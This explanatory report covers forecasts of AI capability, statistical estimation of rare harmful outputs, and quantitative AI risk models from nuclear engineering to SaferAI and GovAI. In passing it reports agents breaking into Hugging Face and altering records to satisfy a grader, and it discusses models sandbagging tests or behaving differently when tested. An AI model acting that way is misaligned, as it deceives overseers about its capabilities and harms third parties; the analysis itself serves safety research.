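By 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report, and by May METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of very long ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at the latest pace. That is longer than the time needed to reach a horizon of one working month in the example above.

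Evaluators can add harder tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of specialist work. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in METR's new set are mostly estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore depends more on judgement and less on measured times than the early points on the chart did.

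Changing the tasks can also shift the trend. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, though, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. That is encouraging, but METR (2026) reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so part of the trend line couldn't have moved.

Even with good timings, equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. On all 12 measures they tried, their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a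 refined version of METR's method did.

The best models can now do tasks well beyond the flat stretch, so it hardly affects current horizons. But nobody has enough data to say whether there is another one between 27 and 167 hours. If there is, models will cross it quickly and the September 2027 date is too late, but the date is too early if difficulty rises more steeply in that range.

### A change of slope

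The two dates for the working month are nine months apart because they assume different slopes. Choosing between them requires judging whether the recent change in pace will last.

Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields, and a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models by trial and error. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. The faster trend may hold for code but not for work that is harder to check.

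AI models may also be speeding up the research that produces the next models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

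If AI does speed up its own development, the doubling time could keep shrinking. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The horizon would then reach a working month after 8.7 months instead of 9.5, a small difference. But the series 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … adds up to 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite within three years. That is impossible, so the assumption must fail at some point, and a forecaster couldn't tell when from the first few doublings. How long the doubling time keeps shrinking matters little for a threshold 2.6 doublings away, but it can determine the forecast for one ten doublings away.

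### Test scores and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic scorer, and most jobs have neither. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Its November update added some tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5's came close.

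Better evidence comes from companies that track agents on their employees' own work, as OpenAI does in *Research acceleration* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80% success, the real-work horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for comparable models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

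Part of that gap comes from the 80% standard. Some of the tasks people give an agent are impossible or too vague for anyone to do. If 15% are, the agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Test designers try to remove such tasks. Agents look much better by the 50% standard, which is easier to meet. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which suggests a 50% horizon of between two and three hours.

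That is still about a tenth of 27 hours. If real work always lagged the tests by a factor of ten, it would be 3.3 doublings behind, and agents would handle a month of real work about a year after they passed the equivalent test. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations. Four months is a short period, but if Naam is right, adding a year to the forecast date isn't enough.

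A date forecast for software also can't simply be applied to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster worried about AI and epidemics needs measurements from biology, and still has to estimate how much harm the measured ability would cause.

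### Scores near the floor

Models often score close to zero on new tests of dangerous abilities. On a chart with a linear scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is almost invisible, even though the model has become ten times as likely to succeed. The choice of scale can also greatly change a forecast. Suppose a score rises from 1% to 4% in a year, and three forecasters each extend a straight line to 50%, each on a different scale.

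- The first uses percentage points. The score gains three points a year and reaches 50% after another 15 years.
- The second uses a logarithmic scale. The score quadruples every year and reaches 50% in 1.8 years, but after 2.3 years it passes 100%, which is impossible.
- The third uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The score reaches 50% in 2.2 years and then levels off below 100%.

The logarithmic and log-odds scales are nearly the same for very low scores, so either works there. Log-odds also work near the top, where going from 99% to 99.9% means a tenfold drop in failures. METR's success curve and the simplified formula for the Epoch index are both straight lines on the log-odds scale. If capability rises steadily, log-odds rise steadily too, while the percentage barely changes for years and then seems to jump.

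Differences between models are also easier to judge this way. A version of GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath, and the version of GPT-5 mini mentioned above scored 19%. GPT-5 mini's odds of success were 2.7 times as high, the same increase in odds as going from 50% to 73%.

Low scores matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 95%. A score of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and it is also ambiguous. A model that fails all 100 tasks in a test may have no ability at all, or it may have a 2% success rate and have been unlucky.

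### The rule of three

Developers have the same problem when a model passes every safety test. If the model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n tests without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

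For 10,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could be far smaller, or zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. A developer would need three billion clean tests to lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models answer billions every day.

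### Predicting failures from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of harmful answers that ordinary tests miss. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. A test that samples only one answer would probably record a pass. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, instead measure the chance that a given query produces the harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. These probabilities can be small but above zero even for a thousand queries that all passed the ordinary test, and the largest of them give some idea of what a bigger sample would contain.

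The method comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample.
2. Turn each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. For many kinds of distribution, the theory predicts nearly a straight line.
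4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. This gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of n queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. On the researchers' straight line, it shrinks by another sixth every time the number of queries grows tenfold:

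| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 47 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the method is to measurement error. If the second measurement had been 1 in 250,000, the last line would be about 1 in 730. A 2.5-fold error in that measurement becomes a roughly 15-fold error at a billion queries.

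Queries that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together pose a large risk. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. The researchers forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

### How well the forecasts did

In the main experiment, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological, asking how to make it. The researchers used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecast against the rest. To save money, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes a single calculation.

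The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When 900 queries were used to predict 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those outside the factor-of-ten range must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were small in absolute terms.

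A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. This matters more than the difference in average error, because a forecast that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

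They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked Claude multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In the hard cases, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error in the predicted probability was 0.14, only slightly better than the bell curve's 0.18. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also be a poor guide to what it would do.

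The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. But attackers change their wording when a request fails, and new users bring new tasks. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The forecasts were checked up to about a thousand times the sample size, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold step, which is too large to check in practice.

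The line also can't predict a kind of failure that hasn't begun to show in the sample. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains an odd phrase that appears once in ten million queries. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss the phrase, and the ten highest scores would come from unrelated queries.

### Cheaper ways to find rare failures

Repeated sampling is impractical for very small probabilities, since measuring a one-in-a-billion chance takes billions of answers. Several groups worked on this problem in 2026. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers have long simulated very rare events.

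One such technique breaks a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-billion outcome can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of this technique. It also introduces a family of scores for very small probabilities, because the Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in them. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of one in 100,000 is 10,000 times too high, yet it worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0000000001. Like the Brier score, the new scores reward honest estimates.

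In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) stop a model partway through its answers and generate more continuations of the ones that seem likely to end in failure. If 10 of 1,000 half-written answers look risky, they might continue each of those 100 times and count every continuation as a hundredth of an answer, so that the final estimate isn't inflated. They identify the risky answers from the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't see.

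Most searches for extreme failures can show that one exists but not how common it is. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating this in models that outsiders can only query. The method searches for prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimates how often such behaviour would occur in a reference set of ordinary prompts. The paper tests it on ten open-weight models and two frontier models.

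The closest follow-up to the 2025 forecasts is *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which measures the risk of individual queries and then predicts the worst case among unmeasured queries. The data were 309 queries in 25 wordings each, with 30% used for measurement and 70% for checking the predictions, which were reliable. But this test extrapolated only from about 2,300 queries to 5,400, so it provides little evidence about extrapolating to a billion.

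All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance and write a program that detects it. That is feasible for a recipe or a runaway computing bill. But before July 2026, few people would have thought to test whether hundreds of agents would organise on an improvised message board and break into another company. Even if someone had, each trial would have involved hundreds of agents working for days, and no developer could have run it 10,000 times.

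## Models that turn AI capability into expected harm

A benchmark score or a time horizon measures what an AI system can do. To turn those measurements into estimates of money lost or people killed, researchers build risk models, which split the path from hazard to harm into steps and assign a number to each. They borrowed the idea from nuclear engineers, who in the 1970s also had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened.

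### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 a US government laboratory calculated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, based on a poll of experts. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts in the 1960s to improve on the poll, both of which AEC staff considered useless. One contractor, working from very limited data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other estimate put the yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

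In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to try again with a tool called a fault tree, which Bell Labs had devised ten years earlier for the US missile programme. The analyst starts from a failure and works backwards to everything that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails one time in 1,000 (these numbers are invented). Multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance. But if both pumps run on the same power supply, and that supply fails one time in 10,000, the chance of losing cooling is about 101 in a million, so a tree that omits the power supply understates the risk about a hundredfold.

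Event trees work in the other direction, from a first mishap to its possible consequences. If a reactor pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails after one break in 100, and the containment building fails in a tenth of those cases, then radioactivity escapes about once in a million years.

Engineers call the shared power supply a common cause of failure, and they had already argued bitterly about such causes. The manufacturer General Electric claimed the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed were less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A single defect had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, even though the system had backups. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, complained of "fake probabilities". He also doubted Rasmussen's project and wondered, "Do we dare undertake such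 a study till we really know how?"

The Reactor Safety Study took nearly 60 experts three years and cost $3 million. By the time it came out in October 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work. The NRC said in its press release that someone living near a reactor had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis.

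The reviewers praised the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". The data were often thin, Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify failures with a common cause, and some of the statistics were questionable. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think the risk estimates were too high or too low, but was sure that Rasmussen's team had been far too confident in them. In January 1979 the NRC told Congress, in a statement sent by its chairman (Hendrie, 1979), that it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account.

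Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It had lost coolant through a small leak, and its operators had made matters worse. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, according to the agency's historian in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. A presidential commission, quoted in Physics Today, blamed poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room, and concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

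The accident restored the study's reputation by confirming its list of ways a reactor could fail. But a single meltdown is weak evidence about whether the study's probabilities were right, and specialists continued to disagree about them. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of four. Today the NRC uses such models throughout its work, together with engineers' judgment.

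### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a version of this approach for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. For cybercrime this gives 560 combinations, which the researchers cut down to a few that are plausible and mostly have precedents.
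2. **Break them into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is usually split further, into stages that must all go well for the attacker.
3. **Set a baseline without AI.** The researchers use crime statistics and case studies, and have an expert check each figure.
4. **Pick indicators.** An indicator is a measurement of an AI system that can stand in for evidence about real attacks. SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can run them on a new model.
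5. **Ask how capability shifts each factor.** Experts look at a benchmark task and imagine criminals using an AI for which this is the hardest task it can reliably solve. They estimate the factor for that AI, and then for others that can solve harder tasks.
6. **Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.** A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses.

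To test the third step, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one model.

The second step requires judgment about how finely to divide a scenario. Narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones, and a detailed model shows where an attack is most likely to fail. But experts answering narrow questions may each have a different attack in mind, so their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out. A detailed list of stages will also miss some routes that an expert answering a broad question might have considered without naming them.

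The result depends mostly on the fifth step, for which there is almost no data. Nobody has measured, for example, how many more criminals would attempt an attack if AI could solve a particular puzzle. The experts therefore give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss and revise their answers in a version of the Delphi procedure. For a model with ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert has to do this 50 times, and the process can take up to a month of part-time work.

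### A worked example

The formula behind the models is short:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Here it is with invented numbers for one kind of online crime:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times | 24% |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 100 | 2 times | 41% |
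| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times | 24% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 times | 11% |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$20 million** | **$108 million** | **5.4 times** | **100%** |

No factor more than doubles, but the expected loss becomes 5.4 times as large because the increases multiply. A company that tested only whether its AI made attacks more likely to succeed would have found a 50% increase. The last column shows each factor's share of the total increase, calculated using logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. SaferAI's researchers do the same to find which factor matters most in each scenario.

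The errors multiply too. Suppose each of the four figures in the "With AI" column could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about four, ranging from $27 million to $432 million. If the experts have misjudged AI in general, all four figures could be wrong in the same direction. The total could then be off by a factor of 16, ranging from about $7 million to $1.7 billion. The lower end of that range is below the $20 million baseline, so the estimate would be too uncertain to show that AI had made things worse.

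### Nine models of cybercrime

SaferAI and outside specialists have applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who have no useful AI, attackers who have the best AI of October 2025, and attackers who have an AI that can solve every task in the two benchmarks used. The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. The more capable AI raised it further. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase.

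The researchers had only included scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, which makes seven out of nine less striking. The result isn't an estimate of how much cybercrime AI affects.

The estimates also rely heavily on AI. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated what AI would change by playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

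Human and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

Three of the four factors in the formula are quantities, so close agreement on probabilities doesn't help much if the quantities are wrong. If all three were 70% too low, the estimated loss would be 97% too low (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03). The actual gap wasn't always that large, but the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

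Both the human and the simulated experts made odd mistakes. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though they were told in the instructions that it could do everything the weaker one could.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell when criminals had the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of the time would get in the way of highly skilled attackers. That may be true, but part of the fall came from the way the simulation handles ranges. For quantities it uses this average:

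mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean estimate of harm even when the experts thought AI would raise the most likely value. In an invented example, a baseline attack most likely costs the victim $1 million but could cost as little as $0.5 million or as much as $10 million, so the mean is $2.4 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely cost to $1.1 million but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.6 million, the mean falls to $1.1 million, less than half the baseline.

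The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of a change in risk in any scenario. This is surprising, because one would expect AI to help criminals do more of the same work. The simulated experts' caution about quantities may have distorted this finding too. If they underestimated the number of attempts, it would look less important than it is.

Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers or treating the results as a forecast. They consider the models more useful for comparing options, such as which defences to strengthen first. The NRC made the same distinction in 1979. The problem with the number of attempts suggests that even comparisons need care here, because the errors don't affect every factor equally.

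The models also assume that criminals have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond. In the invented example, suppose the criminals have only a one-in-four chance of getting past the AI's safeguards. The expected loss is then 0.25 × $108 million + 0.75 × $20 million = $42 million. If the criminals have full access but better defences cut their chance of success from 3% to 1%, the expected loss is $36 million. The researchers left out safeguards because determined attackers could usually get around them, and defences because they thought attackers would adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions were reasonable for 2025, but a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to know how much they reduce the expected loss.

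### Bands instead of numbers

Some researchers think that figures like $108 million suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025, called Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI. As Murray and colleagues describe it, assessors place the likelihood of each harm in a wide band, with the bands together covering many orders of magnitude. They do the same for severity, on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic, and combine the two into one of ten risk levels. The likelihood comes from three questions:

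P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

With hypothetical answers of 90%, 1% and 5%, the probability is 0.045%, or about one in 2,200. If each band covers a tenfold range, this falls in the band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Doubling the second answer to 2% leaves the harm in the same band, so assessors who disagree by that much can still agree on the result. But a safeguard that halved the risk wouldn't change the band either, and tripling the second answer to 3% would move the harm up a band. Bands are therefore a poor way to measure whether a precaution works, though they are good for sorting risks into large and small.

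The method searches for hazards more systematically than SaferAI's does. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they consider the harm the system could do through competence or incompetence. A chatbot might know enough about medicine to help a poisoner, or so little that it recommends the wrong dose to a patient. SaferAI's cyber models cover only misuse, so they would miss errors like the wrong dose. However, a thorough search can produce more scenarios than anyone has time to assess.

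### Networks for setting thresholds

Regulators often want to know whether a risk is above some limit, but they may not be able to tell from an expected loss. A yearly expected loss of $108 million could mean steady losses of about that much, or a 1% chance of losing $10.8 billion. If the limit is a 1% chance of losses above $1 billion, only the second case reaches it.

Several researchers behind the workshop paper proposed a design for this purpose earlier in 2026, using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a table for each effect gives its probability under every combination of its causes. The pump example would have an arrow from the power supply to each pump, showing their common cause. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they are simpler and mostly follow a single attack from beginning to end. The newer design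 covers the wider system, includes defences among the causes, and calculates the probability that a threat crosses the limit. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the tables quickly become unmanageable. An effect with eight yes-or-no causes needs 256 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a single network can't show attackers changing tactics when defences improve and defenders then responding to the new tactics. Modellers can draw a separate copy of the network for each month instead, but every copy needs its own numbers.

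### GovAI's bioterrorism model

GovAI also used a risk model to estimate that AI could raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The model has six factors, including how many people have the relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try, and how many people an epidemic would kill. GovAI estimates most of these factors separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else.

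In the scenario with AI help, the number of people able to make a virus rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. The chance rises less because most of the added people come from groups whose members GovAI considers less likely to try than trained biologists. A model that treated all capable people alike would have overstated the increase in the chance of an epidemic.

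GovAI estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help and 14,000 with it. The 90% range for the second figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, about a 250-fold spread. The central figure also depends on how the simulation is summarised. Multiplying a 1.0% chance by GovAI's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths gives 25,000 a year. The reported 14,000 is lower, probably because it is a median, and a few very bad outcomes would pull the mean up. Anyone comparing such a model with another, or with a legal limit, has to check whether each figure is a median or a mean.

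Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, or from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. This is close to GovAI's result, but the reviewers had already seen the finished analysis, and people's estimates tend to move towards figures they have seen. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had built their own models.

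GovAI's model has an advantage over the cyber models because researchers can run a randomised trial to test its main condition, that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus. In the Active Site trial of mid-2025, novices with AI did no better than those without it. AI has improved a great deal since then, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to see whether the condition holds now.

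The model covers only individuals and very small groups who set out to cause an epidemic. GovAI says that attacks by states, or with agents such as anthrax, need separate models. In a scenario where AI also helps identify dangerous viruses, the estimate rises to 50,000 deaths a year.

### Scenarios nobody included

Nobody can list in advance all the scenarios in which AI might cause harm. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report a concern that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is useful for deciding which precaution to take first, but much less useful for showing that a system is safe.

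The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how a risk model can leave out a scenario. Seven months earlier, SaferAI's researchers had mentioned AI agents as a possible new kind of attacker, but they chose mostly scenarios with precedents, reasoning that new ones would make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. They may well have been right in money terms, since reported losses to ordinary internet crime are about $20 billion a year in the US alone. But the formula couldn't have handled this case anyway, because it multiplies a baseline number of attackers by an increase, and that baseline was zero before AI agents existed. Someone would have had to guess an absolute number.

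Estimates can also miss extreme outcomes within a scenario. SaferAI asks its experts about average damage, and people find it hard to allow for a disaster that is very rare and extremely costly. Murray and colleagues say that this probably makes their totals too low, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. It is hard to guarantee that AI meets such requirements, because developers don't fully understand how their models work.

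Some harms don't fit the formula. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for labour market disruption, biased decisions or other harms that build up gradually. If radiologists get worse at reading scans because they rely on AI, for example, there is no attacker and no attempt that succeeds or fails. A forecaster could still estimate the number of missed tumours, but would need a different kind of model. A regulator who relied on models like SaferAI's might give too little attention to these harms because nobody had estimated them.

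### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose an attack has five stages, and attackers tested on any single stage get through it half the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But if half the attackers can get through every stage and the other half can't get through any, it succeeds 50% of the time.

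SaferAI partly accounts for dependence between factors by asking experts how likely each stage is to succeed, given success in the stage before and the AI's capability. But it doesn't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, even though easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. Modelling every link would be a lot of work, because five factors have ten pairs that could be related, and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume the factors are independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others.

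The most worrying common cause of error is mismeasuring what the AI can do. All the risk models take benchmark results as given. If testers didn't bring out an AI's full capability, or if the AI deliberately did badly, the estimates for every stage of every scenario would be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh all the other uncertainties if the risk models included it. Agents in the July incident altered records to satisfy a grader, so deliberate deception in tests is a real concern.

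### Benchmarks as stand-ins

SaferAI's researchers considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or having an AI do the marking.

Phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. Yet phishing is the scenario with the largest modeled increase from the AI of October 2025. To estimate that increase, simulated experts had to infer how well an AI writes convincing emails from how well it solves security puzzles. AI probably does make phishing easier, but the benchmark score contributes little to the estimate, which mostly reflects Claude's prior assumptions about phishing.

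Each factor also depends on just one benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench. As the tasks got harder, the experts' estimates of AI's effect rose faster for the factors tied to BountyBench. BountyBench's tasks may be closer to real crime, or the five that the researchers selected may have covered a wider range of difficulty. If the wider range explains the faster rise, some of the differences between factors come from the choice of tasks.

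Both benchmarks will also saturate. In October 2025 the best results were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI has advanced so much since then that the estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably closer to today's situation than the estimates labelled as current. Once a benchmark is saturated, it can no longer raise the estimated risk, even if criminals become more capable. The researchers would then need to use harder benchmarks and question the experts again.

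### Checking the models against events

Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models can't be checked against a century of disasters, as a flood insurer's model can, and that the purpose of the models is to avoid the disasters that would provide such a record. Some scenarios are common enough to check, though. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses don't rise, something in the model is wrong. They also predict that once AI solves all of BountyBench, ransomware groups of a certain type should each carry out many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice.

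Smaller effects, such as a 20% rise in fraud losses, would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes. As more criminals use AI for routine work, fewer attacks without AI will also be left to serve as a baseline.

Researchers can instead test parts of a model by comparing its prediction for one stage with the result of a randomised trial like Active Site's. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before such trials begin, which would prevent anyone from adjusting the model afterwards. Trials cannot cover every stage, however, because researchers cannot, for example, recruit a state's spies and randomly assign half of them to work without AI.

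The workshop also suggested building several models with different assumptions. If their estimates of the expected damage differ but they all rank the same precaution first, a government can act on the ranking. Weather forecasters also combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models don't yet have a record of predictions that would justify weighting some more than others, and models that omit the same factor can produce the same ranking because of that omission.

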